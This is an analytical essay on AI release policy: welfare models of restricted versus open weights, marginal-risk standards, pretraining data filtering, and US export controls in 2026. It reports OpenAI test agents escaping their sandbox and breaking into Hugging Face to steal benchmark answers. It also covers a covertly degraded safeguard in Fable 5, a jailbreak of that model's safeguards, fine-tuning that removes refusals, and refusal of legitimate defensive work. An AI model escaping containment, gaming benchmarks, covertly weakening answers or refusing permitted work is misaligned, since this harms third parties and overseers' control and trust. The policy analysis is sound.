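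A head start was the best choice in 80 to 95% of the runs in which Landolt and colleagues varied the weekly chances. This result is weaker than it sounds, because five imaginary experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated those chances from benchmark results. The best length for the head start is even less certain. It was 12 weeks with one flaw, but it also depends on the cost of delay, for which there are no public data.

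More importantly for restricted release, the attacker in this game can't steal the new model or find a substitute during the head start. At Commey's rate, there is about a one in three chance that sophisticated attackers would have a substitute within the 24 weeks. The game also has a single defender, who always gets access, so no defender is shut out. Its result is best read as the case for a head start when nothing leaks and no rival catches up.

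### Adding up benefits and harms

To rank the four policies, Commey gives each a welfare score. The score adds up yearly benefits minus yearly harm, discounted at ρ, and then subtracts a one-time loss, mainly for weights that nobody can recall. Part of the harm comes from opportunistic misuse. The rest depends on the gap between sophisticated attackers and defenders:

gap = starting gap + q_S − (q_D + ηn)

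Here q_S counts only once the attackers have the capability, and the bracketed term counts only once the defenders have it. The defenders' reach, n, is the number of different defenders who take part, and η is how much each increase in reach adds to the defence. A large gap does disproportionately more harm than a small one. In the example, safeguards on open weights prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, but they also reduce defenders' capability by 13% because the model refuses some legitimate work.

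Faster attackers make controlled access less attractive, since it protects people from them for less time. In a simplified version of the model, there is at most one speed at which open release overtakes it. Let θ be the lead that controlled access would have if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, as a fraction of all the harm they would do with immediate access. The policies are equally good when λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) = θ, which gives

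λ_S = ρθ/(1 − θ)

If θ is 0.5, controlled access is better only when attackers wait more than about 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.9, an average wait of just under four months is enough. If θ is above 1, perhaps because opportunistic misuse is very harmful, controlled access is better however short the wait. If θ is below 0, open release is better even when nothing leaks.

With Commey's example values, the full model gives these scores:

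| Policy | Defenders' reach | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | 0.48, then 1.00 | −1.067 |
| Open weights with safeguards | 1.00 | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | 0.18 | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 1.00 | −1.955 |

The best window is surprisingly long, given that a longer head start adds little after the first year. Most of the value of restriction after that comes from postponing opportunistic misuse and the irreversible loss. But the calculation assumes that opportunistic misuse stays at 4% of its open-release level for as long as the developer restricts the AI model. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the calculation overstates how well a long restriction protects against opportunistic attackers.

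The good score for open weights with safeguards also depends on the assumption that many independent defenders find things a few would miss. If η, which represents this effect, is 0 instead of 0.55 and everything else stays the same, Commey's equations give open weights with safeguards a score of −1.84, compared with −1.55 for controlled access and −1.54 for a two-year defender-first window. Immediate release therefore either nearly wins or clearly loses to both forms of restriction, depending on the value of η, which has not been measured.

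Deployment speed can also change how the release policies rank. When Commey added a delay between publishing the weights and using them effectively, immediate release with safeguards did better than the window only if defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers did. That condition is hard to meet in hacking, because attackers can usually skip testing, shipping and installation.

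### The simulation

Because the best policy depends so much on the inputs, Commey calculated it for 2,048 combinations of values for 13 of them, spread evenly over chosen ranges. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

Commey chose the ranges to illustrate how the model works and did not estimate them from data, so the 44% share for open weights with safeguards is not the probability that they are the best policy. Narrower ranges reduce the share for controlled access to 7.7%, and wider ones raise it to 32.3%, almost level with open weights with safeguards at 33.4%. Many of the wins are also small. Of the 642 wins for the defender-first window, 118 are nearly ties.

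The two policies that initially restrict the model win in 49.6% of the combinations, and the two that publish the weights immediately win in the other 50.4%. So the simulation doesn't show whether restricting is better in general. It is more useful for showing which inputs matter, as in this table of how often controlled access wins.

| Input | Lowest quarter of its range | Highest quarter of its range |
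|---|---|---|
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-time loss from controlled access, such as a break-in at the developer | 25.8% | 12.7% |

In this model, opportunistic misuse makes the largest difference. How many ordinary criminals a public release would help and how much everyone else would gain from it matter at least as much as how soon China or another laboratory catches up, the main topic of the debate about Mythos.

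### Risk compared with what?

In Commey's model, each rival's release gives people another way to get a substitute, so the more rivals publish, the less a developer achieves by restricting its own release. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the argument that someone else will publish anyway and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Commey's approach is better for predicting what one company's restriction will achieve, but theirs is better for choosing a rule for all companies, because if each company uses the others as an excuse, none of them will restrict anything.

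Marginal risk has nevertheless become the usual standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way. OpenAI applied this standard in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which compares its open model gpt-oss with models already available, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have safety policies that allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. They argue that weaker safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers knew about the competitor's riskier model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. They find the last condition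 unlikely and the other two questionable.

These conditions are also a good test of whether a substitute makes a restriction pointless. Kimi K3.1 Pro is well known and fairly easy to rent, so it probably meets the first two. But an attacker might still use it alongside Mythos Preview if each model finds flaws the other misses.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn that if developers compare each new model with the riskiest one already available, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. DeepSeek's new release policy makes this kind of comparison. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of ten companies that each add 1% to the risk in the same month and together add 10%. The obvious remedy is to also publish a comparison with a fixed baseline,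 such as the technology of 2023, which would show how much the total risk has changed even when the latest increase is small.

### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a release decision needs and that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different kinds of defenders take, and what it costs them to do so legally
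- how long defenders take to turn access into tested, working protection
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection wider participation produces, and whether a given capability does more for attack or for defence
- how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive data on their own systems

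The measured lag of four to seven months between closed and open models compares release dates, so it does not fill the first gap.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on blocked defensive work. It studied 2,390 requests that students made to AI models in a competition to defend live computer systems. The models refused 12.2% of all requests and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. They refused more often when a request mentioned the student's authorisation. The overall rate is close to the 13% that Commey assumes defenders lose, but this is a coincidence. A refusal may delay a defender by a minute or a whole day, and the models in the study date from 2024.

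Some of the other quantities would be fairly easy to record. Commey suggests recording, for each model, the dates of the announcement, hosted access and publication of the weights, and the date when each group could actually use it. Anthropic's partners presumably know when they got access to Mythos Preview and when they shipped each patch. If they published those dates, even without naming the flaws, outsiders could estimate μ for at least the best-equipped defenders.

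## The case for open release, and for open weights with safeguards

Open weights with safeguards came first more often than any other policy in Commey's simulation, but that result depends on inputs that nobody has measured. The debate over this option is much older than the simulation, and two papers set out the main positions. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had been good for most software and most AI. But they argued that some models likely to appear soon might be so dangerous that the risks of publishing them would outweigh the benefits. They recommended that developers keep such models closed, at least at first, and pursue the benefits of openness in other ways.

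Kapoor and colleagues took a more favourable view in 2024. As Commey summarises their paper, open models bring both benefits and harms because anyone can adapt them and nobody can monitor them well. A hospital can adapt an open model to its own records and keep those records private, but a criminal can also adapt the same model to commit fraud unobserved.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Seger and colleagues were worried about future models, while Kapoor and colleagues mostly assessed existing ones. Much of the disagreement is now about whether Mythos-class models are the kind that worried Seger and colleagues.

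### The arguments for openness

The strongest case for open release rests on four claims: outsiders find faults that developers miss, many defenders need a model they can run themselves, attackers already have substitutes, and earlier warnings about open models were exaggerated.

Outside researchers can study a published model without its developer's permission. This matters more when companies restrict their best models, because the public then has to rely mostly on what the companies say. Nathan Lambert made this point within days of the Mythos announcement, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He argued that strong open models close to the danger threshold make the danger easier to assess, and that relying on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure is "not a tenable equilibrium". His worry has seemed more justified since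 September, when Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of its pre-release tests.

Still, outside scrutiny protects people less in AI than in open-source software. Users of a flawed program want the fix and can install it, but if a published model turns out to be good at planning attacks, attackers will keep their copies. Scrutiny of an open model is therefore mostly useful for deciding what to do about the next one.

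Defenders may need a local model because they can't send their data to another company, or because they can't risk losing access at a bad moment. A model on their own servers keeps working when a vendor's model becomes unavailable. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June, after the US government's order. Aspen Digital notes that organisations now have to plan for losing a leading model, whether a government or the vendor cuts them off.

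The claim about substitutes has grown stronger over the year. Aspen Digital reports that the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced findings like those of Mythos with older Claude models and a good harness, and that another researcher used Kimi K3 to find new flaws in real software. XBOW, which automates security testing, said GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos "if it had been released half a year earlier". Since the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the claim has been hard to dispute for capabilities up to the level of Mythos 5.

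But it only justifies publishing models that are no better than what attackers can already get. The first developer to publish an open model at each new level can't argue that attackers already have an open substitute. In the months after April, most attackers had nothing that could write exploits as well as Mythos Preview, so the claim would have been a poor reason to publish its weights then.

Lambert says the fears about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 "came and went". The record is more mixed, as he partly admits. People expected language models to flood the world with convincing disinformation, and that danger turned out to depend on other things. But the fear that open image models would let people make fake sexual images of others was correct, and he says those models are well past that "red line". *Beyond the Binary*, the report that proposes tiered openness, warns against treating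 the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. GPT-2's harmlessness is weak evidence that a model able to break into a company's network is safe.

### Lambert on cost and the danger threshold

Lambert acknowledged the danger from Mythos and thought hacking might be the point at which publishing a text model above some level of capability becomes "morally grey". He also called it a "total blessing" that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 18 months, because the delay lets people see what the best systems can do before everyone has them. This resembles the argument for giving defenders a head start, but Lambert wanted the delay to come from the ordinary difficulty of catching up. He opposed a general ban on open models because he thought a country that imposed one would lose its influence over the technology and the work would move elsewhere.

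His main reassurance was that far fewer people could afford to run a model like Mythos than could download it, so publishing the weights "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". He guessed that such a model might have about 8 trillion parameters and need around 100 H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. He asked readers not to take these figures as ground truth, since Anthropic had not published the model's size.

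The reassurance has not held up very well. Kimi K3 has about a third of the parameters he guessed. More importantly, many customers can share a machine that costs $10,000 a day, so attackers who rent a model pay only for their own queries. In AISI's tests of K3.1 Pro, even a successful attack cost little. High running costs still make it hard to use such a model secretly on one's own hardware.

Lambert guessed better when he expected open models to fall behind in general ability but stay fairly close in hacking, because he thought most hacking skill came from learning to program. Moonshot's experiments with its training data later supported him on programming. But this makes his position harder to defend, because open models keep up best in the same area where he thought there might be a limit to what should be released openly.

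### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. The company then used an open model to work out what had happened.

The agents came from OpenAI, which was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to turn each of 898 real software vulnerabilities into a working exploit. OpenAI (2026) said in its statement of 21 July and later updates that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters it uses in its products, in order to measure their full ability.

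The test environment had no direct internet connection. The models could only install software packages, through a program called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, used it to move through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the benchmark, and tried to steal them. They worked from a coding environment that a customer of another company, Modal, had left unsecured (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

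According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through the system that processes datasets, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the benchmark, and Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models.

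Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-based monitoring. Its team needed a model to work out what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events, many of them real attack commands. The team first tried hosted commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own servers, so none of the attack data or stolen credentials left the company during the analysis. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the commands that the agents had encrypted, and the team finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

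When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own security team had noticed the unusual activity. Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's staff did not see signs of the escape until the weekend after Hugging Face's announcement.

People soon used the incident to argue for openness. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business depends on open models, but the developer Simon Willison, who has no such stake in Hugging Face, took a similar view. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models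 makes software harder to secure. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, concluded that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform.

The incident is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a model under their own control. Even if a hosted model had refused nothing, Hugging Face would have had to send live credentials to another AI company during the attack, before knowing which company's model was attacking.

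The incident is weaker evidence against restricted release, because the models that refused were on general release with safeguards. Giving vetted defenders a version that refuses less is meant to solve this problem, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for such users after the attack. If Hugging Face had already had that access, a hosted model might have done the analysis. However, a defender has to apply before it knows it will be attacked, and a small organisation with no security staff probably won't.

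AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was also four to seven months behind the best closed models. It was still good enough because reading the records of an attack takes less skill than carrying one out. So the incident supports having good open models available, but not publishing the most dangerous ones. If OpenAI had published its research prototype, Hugging Face might have finished a little sooner, but anyone could have started such an attack. OpenAI concluded in its later technical report that the safeguards on its products would have flagged the break-in as unsafe, but a developer can rely on safeguards like those only while it hosts the model.

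Not every defender could have done what Hugging Face did. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, so at one byte per parameter the weights alone would need ten H100 chips. Unlike a technology company, a school or small hospital doesn't have that hardware, and if it rents the model from a host, it loses some of the privacy of running it locally. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model checked and ready before an attack, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

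The incident is a bigger problem for supporters of withholding, because the model mainly responsible was one that no outsider could use. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public only if the company can contain it. Aspen Digital adds that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

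### What a developer can't take back

The main objection to open weights is that release is permanent. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have done nothing about the copies. Licences are a poor replacement for this kind of control. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open models were put to military use in China although the licence forbade it.

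Safeguards inside a published model are also easy to remove. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers gave their own open model extra training that rewarded it for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its general abilities did not suffer. *Beyond the Binary* points out that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss this.

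People have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so an attacker who lacks the skill to retrain a model can download one of those instead. Commey's assumption that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse therefore seems optimistic. Safeguards will surely stop some people who misuse whatever model is easiest to get, but probably fewer when an uncensored copy is easy to find. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so an attacker wouldn't need an uncensored version for those.

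These weaknesses matter most for the least skilled attackers, who gain the most from release and can rent an open model from whichever host monitors users least. The best reply from supporters of openness is that a second open model gives these attackers little that the first didn't. That is a fair defence of companies that publish open models after Moonshot, but it doesn't defend Moonshot's own release.

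### Openness in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a way between these positions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, finished the report in July 2025. They want developers to open a model only as far as the developers can show is safe. Developers could release the weights of less dangerous models, but would restrict or withhold models that pose a credible threat of misuse.

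For this to work, someone has to decide what counts as safe. Under the report's proposal, that would mainly be government AI safety institutes, which would set risk thresholds and publish test methods. For each release, the developer could present a safety case, which makes precise claims about the model's safety, gives evidence and explains how it supports the claims. According to the report, the most urgent task is to find out what open models can do in specific threat scenarios.

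A common standard is necessary because companies now make very different decisions about similar models. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its score implied, but no one was required to check before DeepSeek published it.

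DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 also has tiers, but they depend on how a model compares with others. A standard based on demonstrated safety would not loosen each time a competitor released a more dangerous model, which would prevent many small increases in risk from adding up. But if one company ignores the standard and makes an equivalent model available to everyone, the other companies' restrictions achieve little. The report accepts that international cooperation is therefore needed, but describes how little there is. The EU has a voluntary code for general-purpose models, the United States had no enforceable rules for open weights when the report was written, and the safety institutes have different priorities.

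A developer also has to show that the model will stay safe after other people modify it. OpenAI made the most detailed public attempt to show this.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before the release. Developers had usually tested whether an open model refuses harmful requests, which reveals little about what it can do once someone removes the refusals.

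The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on narrower material. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and taught it to search the web better. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles that require breaking a small program or code.

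They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of risk. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search. In hacking, the extra training hardly helped. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated networks without hints, and most of their failures came from poor use of time and tools rather than a lack of security knowledge.

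OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological risk from open models but did not advance the frontier. That conclusion was reasonable, and some of the study's shortcuts made it more cautious. For example, the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Other limits may have led them to understate it. They used fairly little training data and simple software for running the model, and they did not try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

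More importantly, a test before release can measure only what attackers could do with the methods and budget testers assume. Kimi K3, for example, became far better at hacking after about three months of further training. Moonshot probably spent far more on this than OpenAI's imagined attacker would, but a state could too. If OpenAI-style tests had cleared Kimi K3 in July, they might have missed most of the hacking ability it could gain by October.

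The reassuring 2025 finding that fine-tuning could not make gpt-oss dangerous at hacking is also out of date. The model was too weak an agent to carry out a long attack, but open models now complete such attacks without any fine-tuning. The researchers expected something like this and warned that developers would then need new ways to stop people from retraining models for harm.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

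One such method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker can't recover it by removing the model's refusals. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge collection of text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that knowledge is hard to remove afterward, which makes filtering the text beforehand attractive.

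OpenAI did a mild version of this with gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets by about half. The cut made no clear difference. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such cut.

A stricter filter worked much better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2026, first posted in 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats. The strong version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A weaker version passed some flagged documents to a second program, which kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

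The researchers tested the models on questions about harmless biology, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing a list of options, and filtering did not reduce their general ability. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, which attackers can usually undo within a few hundred steps. Ordinary retraining on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back.

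O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the limits of filtering. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost, so the main obstacle may be getting good training material. The question set and texts the researchers used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Filtered models can also use information they never learned, and they answered well when given a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal activity on the forbidden topic, stopped this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

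Later work has made the result less certain. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that the filtered models' advantage can largely disappear after preprocessing that takes little compute, so developers can't treat filtering as a guarantee. The researchers could test the models because O'Brien and colleagues had published them, and supporters of openness value this kind of outside scrutiny.

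Other researchers are trying to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training steps that push the model away from a subject during pretraining. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone to bring the model up to an ordinary model's level. They used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and their largest improvement came from a model with 1 billion parameters, less than a thousandth of Kimi K3's size. The result is promising but far from proof that the method would work on a leading model. There is some evidence that size helps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

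But filtering seems poorly suited to removing hacking skill. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Hacking skill is more like a by-product of programming skill, which is probably why K3.1 Pro kept most of it after Moonshot filtered out the security material. A developer that filtered out enough code to make a model bad at hacking would probably also make it bad at programming, and few people would want to use it.

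Another approach would combine openness with restriction. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a training technique that can produce two versions of a model, one with the dangerous capability and one without it. A developer could give the first to trusted users and publish the second. To do this for hacking, the developer would still have to separate the dangerous skill from ordinary programming, which Moonshot's filter mostly failed to do.

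## Who decides who gets access

A developer that keeps its strongest model for trusted users has to decide whom to trust, and many critics of restricted release object to that power more than to the delay in wider access. They worry that a company will favour its partners over its rivals, that a government will use safety rules to pressure companies, and that scientists and smaller countries will lose access to important tools. Events in the summer of 2026 gave some support to each of these worries.

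### One company's list

Anthropic drew up the first list of Mythos Preview users itself. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier accepts that the large software vendors were a sensible place to start, but he objects to a private company making "unilateral decisions" about which critical systems get defended first. If the company overlooks a flaw in the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed will have had no say in those decisions.

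Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab made much the same complaint to Fortune about how much everyone now relies on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). Anthropic had warned US officials about the model at least a month before Nolan's article, but that does not mean the officials approved the list.

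Some security experts and open-source developers go further, telling Fortune that the world would be safer if Anthropic released Mythos so that every defender could use it. They may be right about safety, but release would not have solved the problem of accountability. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, it would also have decided alone, and irreversibly, that every hospital had to face attackers who had the model. Iwry's complaint applies to both decisions, so it is a reason to change who decides, or under what rules, rather than to prefer one release policy to another.

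### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 went to the public. When a user asked Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, it passed the request to a less capable model and told the user it had done so (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

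Anthropic did not tell users when another safeguard affected their answers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics found it in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes its safety tests. Anthropic used it to weaken Fable 5's answers to requests about developing leading AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The Stimson Center describes the hidden safeguard as one against distillation, but that seems to be a mistake, because the system card, which Gizmodo quotes, lists distillation among the visible safeguards.

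The policy drew fierce criticism, some of it from people who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert called the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype "to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic was still using its top model for its own AI research while it sabotaged others who tried to do the same.

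Anthropic apologised within two days, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible. It warned that users might now see more harmless requests blocked. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Simon Willison welcomed the change but thought the company should drop this category of refusals altogether.

Hiding a safeguard may make it harder to evade, because people who see a refusal can reword the request until it gets through, but may not bother if they get a poor answer that looks plausible. Hiding it also makes outside tests of the model on those tasks unreliable, because an honest researcher can't tell whether a poor answer comes from the model's limits or from Anthropic's interference.

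Howard's criticism is harder to answer, and making the safeguard visible doesn't address it. Blocking help with hacking protects third parties, and blocking help with AI development may do so too if faster development is dangerous, but the second restriction also protects Anthropic from competition. Anthropic could more credibly claim to be acting for safety if it had accepted the same limit on its own work. Of everything the company did that summer, this restriction is the best evidence that a company that controls access may favour itself.

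### The export order

In a letter received on 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
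|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations on a government list |
| From 1 July | The public | US organisations first, with talks about other partners |

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

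If those tests are right, the bypass added almost no risk, because a Chinese intelligence officer who wanted these particular results could have got them from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, and nobody else seems to have published a comparison. But Anthropic also reports that government testers at CAISI called both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

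The case for the order is that officials had to act before they knew all this. Someone had got past the safeguards within three days of the launch, and a worse bypass might have followed. Anthropic itself thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak one day, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour at once. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration also says the company didn't take Amazon's concerns seriously at first. A pause of a few days to examine the evidence would have been easy to defend.

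The order did much more than that, and the bypass is an especially weak justification for applying it to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved defenders, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. The official reason in the letter was different and fits Mythos 5 better. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. But that doesn't explain why the order covered Canadians.

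Defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Anthropic's eventual fix was a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. So the order probably did more to slow people securing software than to stop anyone from attacking it. Schneier argued at the time in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the order wouldn't help, because the danger comes from the general rise in AI capabilities and not from one model.

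### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It invites developers to show the government a new model up to 30 days before release, and to agree with officials on "trusted partners" who may use it early. Lawfare reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order says that these steps are voluntary and that it creates no licensing requirement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "gets the balance right".

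OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but at the government's request, it could offer the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". The same day, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to organisations on a list attached to his letter, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". OpenAI got permission for a broad launch in early July.

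Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licence in practice. The government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, although Congress has passed no law providing for this. The centre is a liberal think tank, but people with other politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation complains in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get its licence.

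The best evidence for Conner's view is the testimony that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave to a House committee in July. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler said companies now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order (S&P Global, 2026). A request backed by those tools is hard to call voluntary. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic, because letters of this kind don't need such a review.

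It is less clear that the government used safety as a pretext. The Stimson Center and Conner point out that the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models. Conner adds that the Defense Department was fighting in court to label the company a supply-chain risk. But OpenAI had no such dispute and also had to limit its launch, which suggests that officials really were worried about hacking. Still, OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order that took away a product already in use. That difference might reflect the timing of the Amazon report or a grudge. Conner allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

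Outsiders can't settle this without knowing the rules. Conner says secrecy would let an administration name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee without anyone finding out. There is no sign that this has happened.

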